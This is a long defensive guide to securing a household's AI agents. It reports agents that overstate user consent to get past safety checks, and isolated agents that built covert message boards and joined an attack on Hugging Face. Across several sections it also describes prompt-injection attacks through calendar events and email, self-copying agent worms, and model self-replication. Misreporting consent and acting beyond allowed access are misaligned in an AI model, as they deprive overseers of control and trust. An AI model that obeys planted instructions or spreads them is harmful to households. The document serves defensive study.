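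The combined defence did much better against attacks that didn't adapt. Anthropic ran ten attempts in each of 110 web-browsing scenarios, using attacks developed against an older model. Without extra safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and with auto mode none did. A household can expect similar results against a stranger who sends the same invitation to a thousand people, but results closer to the Shade ones against a determined former friend with technical help.

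### Television speech, falls and real commands

*PromptShield Home*, the study with the missed fall, also tests whether models can judge other sights and sounds in a room. The researchers scripted 17 scenes and acted them out in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. In seven scenes, people speak without addressing the assistant. In three, a television or another screen produces speech or text that resembles a command. Four concern health alerts, including one real fall and a yoga pose that looks like a fall. One shows occupants disagreeing, and two contain real commands.

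For each clip, the system considers one possible action, such as turning off a light or raising an alarm. It can take the action, block it or ask the user. *PromptShield Home* compares nine arrangements of AI models with conventional detectors, which respond to a wake word, a body position or text on a screen.

| Set-up | Acted when it shouldn't (of 14) | Acted when it should (of 3) | Asked the user (of 17) |
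|---|---|---|---|
| Always block | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional detectors | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Video model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Video model with a scene description | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Video model with a speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Video-and-sound model | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Video-and-sound model with a scene description | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Video-and-sound model with a speech transcript | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Majority of three votes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
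| Three specialist models | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text model choosing between two others' answers | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The three specialists considered who was being spoken to, whether the action was safe and whether anyone had authorised it. Their accuracy of 82% was the best of the nine arrangements, but only because they blocked everything, and the always-block rule scored the same.

The study therefore reports two rates. The unsafe-execution rate is the number of wrong actions divided by the number of clips in which nothing should happen. The safe-completion rate is the number of right actions divided by the number of clips that call for action. A system that always blocks scores 0% on both, and the second score shows that it is useless.

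More information didn't reliably help. Adding speech transcripts made the video model less safe because transcription errors led it to act on four clips instead of none. The video-and-sound model changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips over five repeated runs, although it looked cautious because it kept asking the user. Giving the video model more frames raised its response time from 4.9 to 8.6 seconds without recovering the missed actions. At 64 frames or more, it also wrongly acted on a clip it had previously got right.

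The detectors and the basic video model made different mistakes. A system that picked the correct answer whenever either one gave it would have been right on 16 of 17 clips. Nobody has built such a system, and choosing between the two answers is most of the difficulty.

Seventeen clips are too few to establish how any of these systems would perform in a home. A model that correctly carried out half of all real commands would still miss all three in the test one time in eight. Zero mistakes in 14 clips is compatible with a true rate of unsafe actions as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Rerunning the same clips shows how consistent a model is, but not how it would handle other scenes.

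The result for conventional detectors is even weaker evidence. The researchers never ran these detectors, and every clip contains a cue that would set one off, so 14 out of 14 doesn't measure how often a real smart speaker misfires in everyday use.

The study gives a reason not to let a model decide alone whether to open a window when a voice in the room asks for it. A household can tolerate a lamp that sometimes responds to the television, but a person has to be accountable for the decision to open a window.

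### Which actions to ask about

Asking a person makes sense when that person knows something the software doesn't. A resident knows whether they wanted fresh air, and can check whether a child is leaning on the windowsill. But they can't know whether an update to the supermarket's tools is safe, so asking them to approve it would only shift the blame to them.

The action should also be rare and serious enough to justify an interruption. In the example household, such actions are moving the window, deleting calendar events and following an outside message that proposes more than a routine change. Changes to lights and heating don't need confirmation, because fixed limits already cap the damage. Unlocking the door shouldn't trigger a prompt either, because the household has decided that no agent may do it, and a prompt would let an attacker reopen that decision with every request.

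A prompt for the window might look like this:

```
Open the living-room window by 10 cm?

When:     now
Source:   the planner made this request after reading
          a calendar event from outside the household
At home:  Anna

[Keep closed]    [Open 10 cm]

If nobody answers by 10:20, the window stays closed.
```

The prompt gives the device, the amount and the time because the resident is approving those details. The source line comes from the labels described earlier. It is the most useful line during an attack, because Anna knows that her dentist has no reason to control her window.

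The prompt leaves out the text of the calendar event because an attacker wrote it and could use it to give a plausible reason for the command, such as a gas leak. Chang and colleagues similarly note that making hidden instructions visible doesn't ensure that the user will understand or reject them. Anna can still read the event in her calendar.

### Why the gate has to ask

Many assistants write their own confirmation questions. An attacker who compromises the agent can therefore influence what the user is asked. The agent might ask "Shall I finish setting up your morning?" and treat a yes as permission to open the window. In Gray Swan's contest, an attack counted only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, so all 8,648 successful attacks involved concealment.

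Agents can also misreport consent when no attacker is involved. While monitoring its own use of Fable 5.1 and its sister model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and related behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. In tests, Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

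A model may fail to ask for confirmation. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* (2026), a third-party summary that its publisher marks as unverified, lists GPT-5.6 Sol's scores for confirming actions on a computer as 0.99 for high-risk actions, 0.98 for financial ones and 0.93 in general. Those are good scores for a model, but a gate that holds every call to open the window for confirmation works even when the model doesn't ask.

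The gate should fill in a fixed prompt template with the values from the call it is holding. An approval covers that call once, within the five minutes the household's rules allow. If the agent changes 10 centimetres to 30, the gate has to get a new approval.

The household's answer also needs to come through a channel that no agent can use. If the gate sends an approval link by email, the mail-and-calendar agent can open it. An agent that operates a phone by tapping the screen, like the phone agent in HearthNet, could press an approval button there. The household can put the button in an app that requires a fingerprint, or on a wall panel that no agent controls.

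Consent has to come after the prompt and refer to the action in it. "Thanks" doesn't count, since people say it without thinking about the action. A spoken "yes" isn't much better, since it could come from a television or from someone answering a different question.

Some residents can't easily use a phone and need to confirm by voice. The gate could show or speak a random number and ask the resident to say it with the action, as in "open the window, four seven". An earlier recording wouldn't contain the right number. A visitor in the room could still say it, so the household would have to decide whether to accept that risk.

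### Approval by habit

People often dismiss security prompts, but how often depends on the prompt. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past about a tenth of the malware and phishing warnings in Firefox and a quarter of those in Chrome. For warnings about a site's security certificate, the shares were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

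Continuing past a warning wasn't always a mistake, since many certificate warnings appear on harmless sites. The two browsers also had different users and designs, and a browser warning differs from a question about a window in one's own home. Still, the range from 10% to 70% is evidence against assuming either that people read every prompt or that nobody reads any.

The frequency of confirmation prompts is the easiest part for a household to control. A resident who gets two prompts a week has some chance of noticing an odd one, but would learn to press "yes" out of habit within a day if a video-and-sound model prompted for confirmation of nearly every scene. If prompts become frequent, the household should change the rule that triggers them, either by allowing the action automatically within a set limit or by forbidding it.

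The gate can also make careless approval less likely:

- It offers no "always allow" button for protected actions.
- It makes "Keep closed" as easy to press as "Open 10 cm".
- After a refusal, it blocks the same request for an hour, so that a compromised agent can't keep asking until someone gives in.

Careless approval does less damage when other controls have already removed most dangerous choices, as in the tests of Progent's generated rules. In the example household, the worst result of a careless tap is a window open 10 centimetres while someone is at home.

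### Who may ask and who may answer

A rule that "a resident confirms" assumes that the residents are adults, are at home and want the same thing. The only clip of conflicting occupants in *PromptShield Home* treats both blocking the action and asking the user as correct answers, which leaves open which user to ask. The household has to settle that in advance, perhaps like this:

| Person | May request through an agent | May confirm |
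|---|---|---|
| Adult resident at home | Anything the policy permits | Moving the window; deleting their own events |
| Adult resident away from home | Lights, heating, groceries, their own mail and calendar | Deleting their own events |
| Child | Lights and heating | Nothing |
| Guest | Lights and heating, until they leave | Nothing |

A microphone can't reliably identify who is speaking, so the gate can give every unidentified voice a guest's permissions. Anyone, including a voice on television, can then turn on a lamp or change the heating within the household's limits. For a spoken request to open a window, the gate sends a confirmation prompt to an adult's phone.

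The occupancy rule must also account for children, since a motion sensor may be detecting only a six-year-old. The rule for the window should require an adult's phone on the home network as well as movement in the house. An adult who went out and left their phone at home would defeat this check, but the gate would still need a fingerprint before it opened anything.

Owners who are away from home have the authority to decide but don't have the information they need. A parent at work who is asked about moving the window doesn't know whether someone at home requested it or whether a hand is in the way, so the table lets only an adult at home move the window. Someone who lives alone and needs help may prefer to let a carer confirm remotely, and should choose one who will phone before answering.

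If two adults at home disagree about opening the window, the refusal can take priority, because leaving it closed rarely harms anyone. This would be a bad rule for heating, since it would let one adult keep another cold. Heating disputes are better settled at the wall thermostat than through an agent.

An abusive partner with an account is a harder case, because the controls so far treat that person as a legitimate user. The login is valid, the request carries a trusted label, and the abuser can give any confirmation the gate asks for. Chang and colleagues warn that a trusted source isn't entitled to have every instruction obeyed. This applies to people as much as to documents, so permission to control the heating doesn't give one adult the right to watch another through the camera.

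The household's policy helps a little, because its bans and heating limits apply to agents no matter who instructs them. But the gate checks only agents, so a partner can bypass it by opening the camera's own app or changing the thermostat from the maker's website.

Other protections have to come from the devices and their makers. Each adult should have a separate account, so that one person can't approve actions in another's name. The camera should have a physical shutter and a light that comes on whenever someone is watching. Heating, lights and doors should work by hand, and a person in the room should be able to override a remote command. No account holder should be able to remove another adult without that adult learning of it.

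Even that last protection can cause harm. If someone removes an abusive partner's access, a notice to the partner or the sudden loss of a camera feed may provoke violence. A product that lets people remove an account should warn them of this first and point them to a domestic-abuse service, preferably on a screen that leaves no trace in the shared app.

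## Separating agents so that one cannot use another's powers

A resident who taps "Open 10 cm" out of habit lets one bad command through. What else an attacker can do depends on what the misled agent can reach. If four agents share files, logins and a conversation, a sentence planted in the mailbox may steer all of them.

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, reviewed research on attacks against agents. They argue that prompt injection, tool misuse and poisoned memory often share a cause, a missing boundary between two parts of the system. They think dividing memory and privileges may be a more reliable defense than filtering prompts. A household can set up six such boundaries, but none of them blocks everything.

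| What the household separates | What this stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Processes and containers | An agent reading another agent's files | Anything the agents may send each other |
| Credentials | An agent logging in to a device directly | Permitted calls made for a bad reason |
| Conversation context | Planted text reaching every agent at once | Replies that one agent passes to another |
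| Long-term memory | A planted note turning up in another agent's work | Notes the agents share on purpose |
| Messages between agents | Orders hidden in free text | False values in the correct fields |
| Home network | A compromised device connecting to the others | Commands sent through the hub or a maker's server |

### Containers and credentials

An operating system gives each running program its own memory. But programs under the same user account can usually open the same files, so a mail agent could read the file that contains the hub's access token. The household can run each agent in its own container, which gives the agent a restricted view of files and network connections.

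Containers on one computer share the core of its operating system, and a flaw there can let a program break out of its container. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) cites three known flaws that let programs gain extra privileges. If the household can spare a second small computer, the gate should run on it.

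A container does little good if the token is inside it, because whoever controls an agent can use, copy or send away any password the agent can read. Keeping the logins in the gate prevents this and lets the household cut off one agent without changing the hub's password for the others.

In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway of this kind in EdgeCitadel, a system for running agents across several computers. In their design, agents never hold device credentials, and the gateway checks each command again just before it goes to the device. They ran 161 trials with real lamps controlled through Home Assistant and compared the hub's record of lamp changes with the gateway's log. All 1,870 changes matched a logged command. A household can make the same comparison, since an unmatched change would reveal a way around its gate.

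Shared credentials can also connect agents that are supposed to be separate. Zhan and colleagues report that during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in July 2026, agents that should have been isolated had the same login to a software repository and used the repository as a message board. OpenAI stopped the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days newly started agents had built another board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

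A shopping list that two household agents can both edit could also give an attacker a path from one agent to the other. Each agent should therefore have its own account, even for services that seem harmless, and the list of possible attack paths should include every file or page that more than one agent can write to.

### A separate model instance for each app

In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built an assistant in which every app has its own process, model instance, conversation and memory. A central program, which the paper calls a hub, mediates between the apps. It is unrelated to the hub that controls household devices.

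1. The mediator receives the user's request. A planning model reads the request, earlier conversation and descriptions of the apps, then chooses the apps it needs.
2. Ordinary code starts the chosen app and gives it the necessary data, with the user's permission.
3. If that app needs help from another, it asks the mediator for a function, such as finding a file. The mediator supplies the format for the request and the reply, but not the name of the other app.
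4. Code checks the format and discards anything malformed. The user approves the exchange, and the mediator adds a warning if its original plan didn't include it.

The researchers tested this design with GPT-4 on 1,598 attacks. Of these, 544 were new attempts to steal data from the assistant's central memory, and the rest came from InjecAgent, the benchmark used to test ACE.

| Attacker's aim | Succeeded without isolation | Reached a permission request with isolation |
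|---|---|---|
| Control another app | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| Steal another app's data | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| Steal data from central memory | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All attacks | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The two columns measure different things, because an attack that reaches a permission request fails if the user refuses. Each request came with a warning. A user who approved every request would have let through at most 7.6% of the attacks, so isolation stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded before the user had to decide. GPT-4 is old, and current models would probably ignore more of these attacks in either design.

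Isolation didn't reduce the share of test tasks that the assistant completed with apps. It added less than 30% to the response time for about three quarters of requests, and more when a request involved many apps. The approval prompts may be a bigger burden than the delay, because one exchange between two apps can require three approvals unless the user has saved a permission. A household can avoid most of these prompts by deciding in advance which agents may exchange which data.

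IsolateGPT isn't designed to stop an injection from misusing the app that reads it. An email containing an injection could still make the mail-and-calendar agent delete other messages, because that agent has the tools to do it. The household could split this agent into one that reads mail and one that sends mail but never opens incoming messages.

### Memory that outlasts a conversation

Separate memory also prevents accidental leaks. In one IsolateGPT test, a user gave a medical app details of heart surgery and asthma, then asked a travel app to book a flight. The travel app's description called for "personal user information" without specifying which. In the unprotected assistant, the model sent the medical details to the travel app. IsolateGPT asked the user before sharing anything, and when the user declined, the travel app asked for the details it was missing.

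The mediator's memory is a weak point in the design. It records conversations with every app, and the planning model reads from it. Wu and colleagues treat its contents as vetted, so if a reply quotes a planted calendar title, the planning model could read that title a turn later. As with CaMeL, the software has to keep such replies where the planning model can't read them.

The other three agents need separate memories too. If the shopping agent has to know that a child is allergic to nuts, a resident can enter this in the household's settings. Letting the shopping agent read the mail agent's notes instead would also expose it to anything strangers had planted there.

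### Typed fields instead of free text

Agents still have to exchange results, but free text can carry orders along with the facts. A typed field can contain only one kind of value, such as a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. For tomorrow's first event, the calendar agent might send:

```
event:   4127
start:   2026-12-07 08:30
end:     2026-12-07 09:15
origin:  outside the household
```

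Software outside both agents rejects any value that doesn't fit its field. For example, it rejects "Open the window" in the start field because it isn't a time. If a resident wants to hear the title of event 4127, the program that produces the spoken reply can look it up and insert it after the planner has finished.

The types have to be narrow for this to work. A field called "note" that accepts 500 characters is still free text. Wu and colleagues suggest that software could check web addresses automatically, as it does dates and whole numbers, but a correctly formed address can still be dangerous. The attack that stole meeting titles from Gemini sent them out as part of a web address. The household should accept only addresses on a list it already has.

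Some results, such as a summary of a long email, are too varied for fixed fields. The software can show the summary to a resident without giving it to another agent. If another agent has to use the summary, it needs to carry the untrusted label and its restrictions.

### Deciding which agents may talk

The planner needs to contact the device agent, but the mail-and-calendar agent doesn't. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to enforce rules about which agents may contact each other when the agents belong to different people, for example two calendar agents arranging a meeting. A central service, the Provider, keeps a register of people and their agents.

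1. A person proves their identity and registers each agent, with a contact policy that says which agents may contact it and how often. Agents can't register other agents.
2. Suppose agent B wants to contact agent A. The Provider checks A's policy and, if it permits the contact, gives B one of A's one-time keys.
3. The two agents use this key to compute a shared secret. A then sends B an encrypted token with an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and B's own public key.
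4. B attaches the token to each request. The agents communicate directly until the token expires or reaches its limit, and B then has to return to the Provider.

The public key in the token prevents another agent from using a stolen copy. If the thief also has B's secret keys, the copy works until the token expires or someone blocks B.

In tests with eight kinds of misbehaving agent, SAGA refused seven, including those that used an expired token, impersonated another agent or weren't on the contact list. The eighth had a valid token, so SAGA could only limit how long it had access and how many requests it made. The checks added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes.

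In a home, the eighth case is a misled planner. The device agent's policy would allow requests only from the planner, so a direct request from the mail-and-calendar agent would fail. But the policy has to allow the planner's requests, and Gemini's planner passed on the command to open the window. Limiting a token to ten requests would not prevent this, because the window would open long before the token ran out. The gate therefore still has to check what a request would do, even after SAGA has confirmed who sent it.

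SAGA also assumes that every agent has a public internet address, and it leaves out discovery on a local network. Most home routers block incoming connections, and the risk of making agents reachable from anywhere would outweigh the benefit. The household can instead keep the register on its own gate, with the same contact lists and expiring tokens.

This makes the gate a tempting target. Laws and colleagues attacked SAGA through a compromised Provider, which could hand out extra keys or discard an owner's order to revoke an agent. Their strongest remedy runs copies of the Provider on several machines that must agree on each decision. This setup handled about 1% as many common requests as the original. Monitoring the logs kept about 95% of the original capacity, and sending test queries to check the answers kept about 85%. A home makes few requests, so capacity is less of a problem than maintaining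 several machines. Test queries are the easiest of these to adopt, since an agent can occasionally attempt a forbidden contact and a resident gets an alert if it succeeds.

### EdgeCitadel's delegation tree

A contact list allows the planner to give the device agent work, but doesn't limit what that work may involve. Security engineers speak of a confused deputy when a program with broad powers uses them on behalf of someone who has none. EdgeCitadel reduces this risk by narrowing permissions whenever one agent delegates to another. The agent that hands out the task is the parent, and the agent that receives it is the child. Zhan and colleagues give the rule as:

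Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child) ∩ Scope(parent)

An agent's grant is everything the administrator allows it to do, and its scope is what it may do in the current task. Each permission combines a type of action with a stated target, such as setting the temperature on the living-room thermostat. The symbol ∩ means only the permissions that appear in both sets, and ⊆ means that the child agent gets those permissions or fewer. The task also has a deadline, a lease and a quota, which cover any further tasks the child agent hands out.

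Suppose a resident says, "What's on tomorrow? And turn the lights off and the heating down." The gate gives the planner permission to read the calendar, switch the lights and set the thermostat. When the planner delegates the second part, the software works out the device agent's scope:

| Permission | Planner's scope | Device agent's grant | Device agent's scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Yes | No | No |
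| Switch the lights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set the thermostat to 16–21 degrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open the window by up to 10 cm | No | Yes | No |

The device agent may ask to open the window at other times, but not during this task. Reading the calendar is excluded for the opposite reason, since the planner has that permission and the device agent doesn't.

Suppose the mail-and-calendar agent reads a planted event title while looking up tomorrow's events. Its scope contains only permission to read the calendar. If it tries to give the device agent a task, the two agents have no permissions in common, so the new task would have none. If the title misleads the planner instead, the planner can't delegate permission to open the window because it doesn't have that permission. A resident's later "thanks" shouldn't add any device permissions either.

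All of this depends on the first scope in the tree. The rule can narrow permissions as they pass down the tree, but it can't correct a planner that starts with every permission. The first scope should therefore be derived from the resident's words before the planner reads any outside text, as Conseca's generated rules are.

In 50 trials with agents that tried to delegate work beyond their scope, EdgeCitadel detected the violation every time, typically within 0.14 seconds. Its record-keeping added between 0.17 and 0.84 seconds to a handoff, which is small compared with the time a model takes to answer. The researchers excluded attackers who adapt to evade the system and assumed that the controlling software on each computer was sound.

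The tree also controls only what agents can do and does not check whether their data is true. A false indoor temperature can pass from one agent to the next while each stays within its scope. AIRLOCK, which runs on top of EdgeCitadel, traces such data after an alert.

### Dividing the home network

On an undivided home network, an attacker who has compromised a television can use it to try to connect directly to the camera or the hub, without an agent's help. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that uses a language model to break into one machine after another on a realistic test network. The model runs on captured hardware, so no AI company can stop the program by closing an account.

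Anthropic has warned that small models may soon copy themselves across household devices. The warning comes from Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), which reports tests of the steps involved. A model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that copies might take days to double in number, which would leave some time to react, but there would be no central point at which to shut them all down.

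Many routers can divide a home network into segments and restrict the connections between them. The example household could use one segment for phones and laptops, one for the agents and the gate, and one for devices. Because the gate makes the calls to the mail service and the shop, the agents themselves need very few connections:

| Source | May connect to |
|---|---|
| Each agent | The gate and the model provider |
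| Gate | The hub, the mail service and the shop |
| Hub | Household devices |
| Camera | The hub |
| Other devices | The hub, and the maker's server if they need it |

The router blocks everything else, including outgoing connections, so a compromised agent can't download new instructions from an attacker's website or upload the household's mail there. If the models run at home, the agents need no internet connection. Data can still leave through a permitted route, such as an email to someone in the address book.

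Devices that depend on their maker's server are harder to contain. An agent with the login for that server could send it a command over the internet, and the server would pass the command to the lamp without it ever crossing between network segments, so that login belongs in the gate too. Lamps that use a separate radio system such as Zigbee take their commands from the hub's radio, so dividing the Wi-Fi network doesn't affect them.

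A developer may leave the login out of a local tool server, such as an MCP server on a home computer, on the assumption that only trusted programs can connect. But if the server accepts connections from the whole network, any compromised device on that network can call the server's tools. Even a server that accepts connections only from its own computer may be exposed to a malicious web page open in that computer's browser. Each server should accept connections from as few places as possible, require a secret from the gate, and reject requests from unknown websites.

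Segments also stop some devices from finding each other. Many televisions, speakers and printers announce themselves with a message to everything on their own segment, and routers normally don't forward it to other segments. A phone on one segment then can't find a television on another, and the owner may think the television is faulty.

The hub can find the devices itself if it has a connection to the device segment. The household can also give a device a fixed address, or run a small program that repeats the device's announcements in another segment. An announcement only lets the phone discover the television, so the router also needs a rule that lets this phone connect to it. Allowing all traffic between the two segments would also restore casting, but it would remove the protection of keeping them separate.

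For their *EdgeCitadel* test system, Zhan, Zhang and Haddadi (2026) linked a desktop computer, a small server and a phone through a mesh VPN, an encrypted private network between chosen machines. This avoids opening the router to the internet, but the network still needs its own access rules. Without them, a compromised machine can try to connect to all the others.

### Injections that copy themselves

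A planted instruction can tell an agent to pass it on to other agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarises the early experiments. One, called Morris II, used an email that made an assistant leak data and forward the same text to the next assistant. Another put a manipulated image into the memory of one agent in a simulated population of up to a million, and the attack spread to almost all of them as they talked in pairs.

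More recent tests used software that people actually run. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, the personal agent whose behavioural limits are in a text file. The attack has three stages:

1. A message persuades the agent to copy the attacker's text into a file that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session.
2. After a restart, the text is among the agent's standing instructions, and the model treats it as authoritative.
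3. The agent adds the same text to its messages to other agents. If a recipient doesn't comply, the agent continues the conversation and tries again.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded from start to finish in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. It could spread through at most five agents in a row. Versions that used a web address or an installable skill spread through more than four agents on average. Plain-text versions averaged three agents because the wording deteriorated as agents repeated it.

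Warnings in the agents' instructions helped only partly. The most specific one reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Blocking the harmful command did more to prevent immediate damage, but the text stayed in the startup file and the agent kept passing it on. Such an agent seems to work normally until someone gives it a new permission that the text can exploit.

A household can interrupt this at the first stage by making startup files read-only for agents, so that only a resident can change them. Some versions of the attack use a web address, which lets the attacker change the instructions after the agent has adopted them. Limits on outgoing connections help against these versions.

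Running a different product for each agent isn't enough to keep them separate. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports an attack that spread between different agent frameworks through saved files, without anyone clicking on anything. The study also found that reading a file can be more dangerous than writing one, because reading brings the planted text into the model's context. Permissions for a shared folder usually restrict who may write to it, but the household should also restrict which agents may read it.

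How a message arrives also affects whether it spreads. *Mind Viruses* (August 2026) tested ideas that agents pass to one another. When the agents used a local imitation of a social network, they were much more sceptical of the posts they retrieved, and other posts distracted them. This is little reassurance for a home, where a few agents contact each other directly and expect every message to be about a task.

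EdgeCitadel's earlier version limited a chain of delegations to five steps and 90 seconds. It also compared the first 200 characters of each message to detect loops. These limits stop agents from sending each other work forever, but a five-step chain can still reach every agent in a four-agent home. The comparison would also miss a loop if the opening words of its messages changed.

Typed fields should be more effective, since a field for a start time cannot hold a paragraph that copies itself. The paragraph could then spread only outside the house, through the mail-and-calendar agent, which can still write to everyone in the address book. Limiting that agent to, say, 20 messages a day would slow the spread to other people's assistants.

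### What a compromised mail agent can reach

The example household has four agents and five devices, which makes 20 agent-device pairs. A pair is open if an attacker who controls the mail-and-calendar agent can get the agent in that pair to operate the device. The count of open pairs starts from a careless but plausible installation, in which all four agents run under one computer account, can execute commands and can read the hub's token.

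| Protection, added step by step | Open pairs | Devices the attacker can operate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | All five, through any agent |
| Separate containers, with all credentials in the gate | 5 | All five, through the device agent |
| The household's fixed rules | 3 | Lights, boiler, and the window if a resident confirms |
| Contact lists, typed fields and a scope for each request | 1 | Boiler |

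Moving the credentials removes 15 pairs because only the device agent may now send the gate requests to operate a device. The other five pairs stay open because the mail agent can still mislead the planner with free text, and the planner can pass the command on. Rules that ban the camera stream and the door close the routes to those two, and the last step closes the routes to the lights and the window.

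The boiler remains because residents sometimes want the calendar to control it, for example to warm the house before the first meeting. A request to follow the plumber's email would also reopen the pair for the window, but a person would have to confirm the command.

Counting pairs treats a lamp and a front door as equal, and it leaves out what the mail agent can do with mail, such as revealing the family's holiday dates. The count also assumes that the gate works. An attacker who took over the gate would have every credential in the house except those the household never gave the gate. The gate doesn't need the lock's credential, since no agent may unlock the door.

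## Recording injection attempts and what the agents did

When the gate blocks a planted command to open a window, nobody in the house notices. Without a record, the household won't find out that someone has sent it three hostile invitations in a week. If a command does get through, a resident can use the record to look up what the agent had read before it acted.

### What an entry contains

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built a recorder for agents that work through long tasks. In *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), each entry includes the proposed call, the result of the rule check, any human approval, the command that ran, its effect, the content the agent had read, the software versions and the agent that delegated the task. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns. Another reason to leave it out at home is that planted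 text can shape an agent's explanation as easily as its actions.

Suppose someone repeats the calendar attack on the example household, and the device agent tries to open the window. The gate might write this entry:

```
entry:          20418
time:           2026-12-07 10:15:08
written by:     gate, policy version 12
session:        932, opened by a voice request at 10:13
agent:          device agent, on a task from the planner
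task allows:    reading the calendar
content read:   calendar event 4131, from outside the household
proposed call:  move_window, living room, open, 10 cm
decision:       blocked
reason:         the task doesn't allow window commands
approval:       not requested
command sent:   none
device state:   closed, sensor reading at 10:15:09
suspect text:   in the locked store, keyed hash 7c1e...a4
previous hash:  e09b...31
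this hash:      52fd...c8
```

An action's arguments are easy to leave out of a log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a current draft standard for agent permissions requires seven fields in every audit record but not the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. Without them, a log entry for opening a window wouldn't show whether it was opened by 10 centimetres or all the way.

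The device state comes from a sensor on the window, because someone may have opened the window another way even if the agent's call was blocked. For a call that needs approval, the entry should name the person who answered the gate's own prompt. In a teaching example, Zhao describes an agent whose log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval.

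Fixed fields also make the log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and looked for the safety check that had applied to a harmful command. A plain text search returned 79 matches, one of which was right, while a search by field returned only the right one. They wrote both the failures and the queries, so a real incident would probably be messier.

### Who should write the record

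Agent programs usually write their own logs. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the program that wrote it. Such logs can be incomplete even without an attack. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, rejected some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections, and the logs still looked complete.

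Even careful readers often miss tampering. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 records and asked models and people whether anyone had tampered with them. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. The human panel flagged 37% and 10%. It worked far better to have software outside the agent program keep a second record, then check each record against the other. This exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 untouched records.

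In the example household, the gate is the natural place to write the log because every tool call has to pass through it. It doesn't receive the messages between an agent and its model provider, so it would miss a dropped reply like SWE-agent's, but a reply that leads to no tool call doesn't operate any device. A proxy could record those messages too, but it would have to store every agent conversation in the house, which doesn't seem worthwhile.

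The hub's history of device changes can serve as the second record, as it did in the AIRLOCK trials. A change without a gate entry may mean that an agent got around the gate, or that a resident used a switch or an app. A gate entry without a matching device change usually means that the command failed.

### HearthNet's observer agent

HearthNet, the smart-home system with leases, has a separate agent called Dewey that keeps the record. Dewey runs on its own small computer and receives a copy of the messages the other agents exchange. It saves tasks, device changes, settled conflicts and recoveries from failures to a Git repository, with the time, sender and outcome of each. Dewey issues no commands and holds no device credentials, so an attacker who took it over couldn't use it to operate devices directly.

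In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, all 153 events reached the repository. This is evidence that the recorder didn't lose messages, but some actions may not have produced a message at all.

Although Dewey has no credentials, it can also influence the leases the root agent issues, because the same repository stores the policy and the home's recorded state, and the root agent relies on both. Dewey is a language model that reads the other agents' messages, so a stranger's text in one of those messages could lead it to record a false state or loosen the policy. The trial excluded compromised agents, so it didn't test this. A household can copy the separate computer and the lack of credentials, but an ordinary program should write the records, and the policy should be stored where that program can't change it.

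### How chained hashes reveal tampering

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different hash. In a chained log, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, computes it as

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, cᵢ)

where i is the entry's number, cᵢ its contents in a fixed format and SHA-256 a standard hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives it a fixed starting value. To check the log, a program recomputes every hash from the beginning and reports the first mismatch.

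Suppose an attacker gets into the gate and changes entry 20418 from "blocked" to "approved by Anna". The entry's hash changes, but entry 20419 still contains the old one, so the check fails. The attacker can then recompute entry 20419 and every later entry, because the formula is public. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a similar log for robots, warns that a chain alone doesn't prevent someone from replacing the whole log.

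The household therefore needs a copy of the latest hash somewhere the attacker can't reach. If the gate sends the hash to Anna's phone every night, a rewritten log won't match the copy. *AuthGuard-R* suggests that high-risk systems store an outside copy after every privileged action, which at home could mean after every attempt to move the window.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A plain chain detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those at the last entry, which has no later entry to expose the change. It also couldn't detect someone keeping two different versions of the log. The full system, which also hashes entries in batches and publishes the results, detected every attack. It took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per entry, so a household with 1,000 entries a day would need less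 than 200 megabytes of storage a year.

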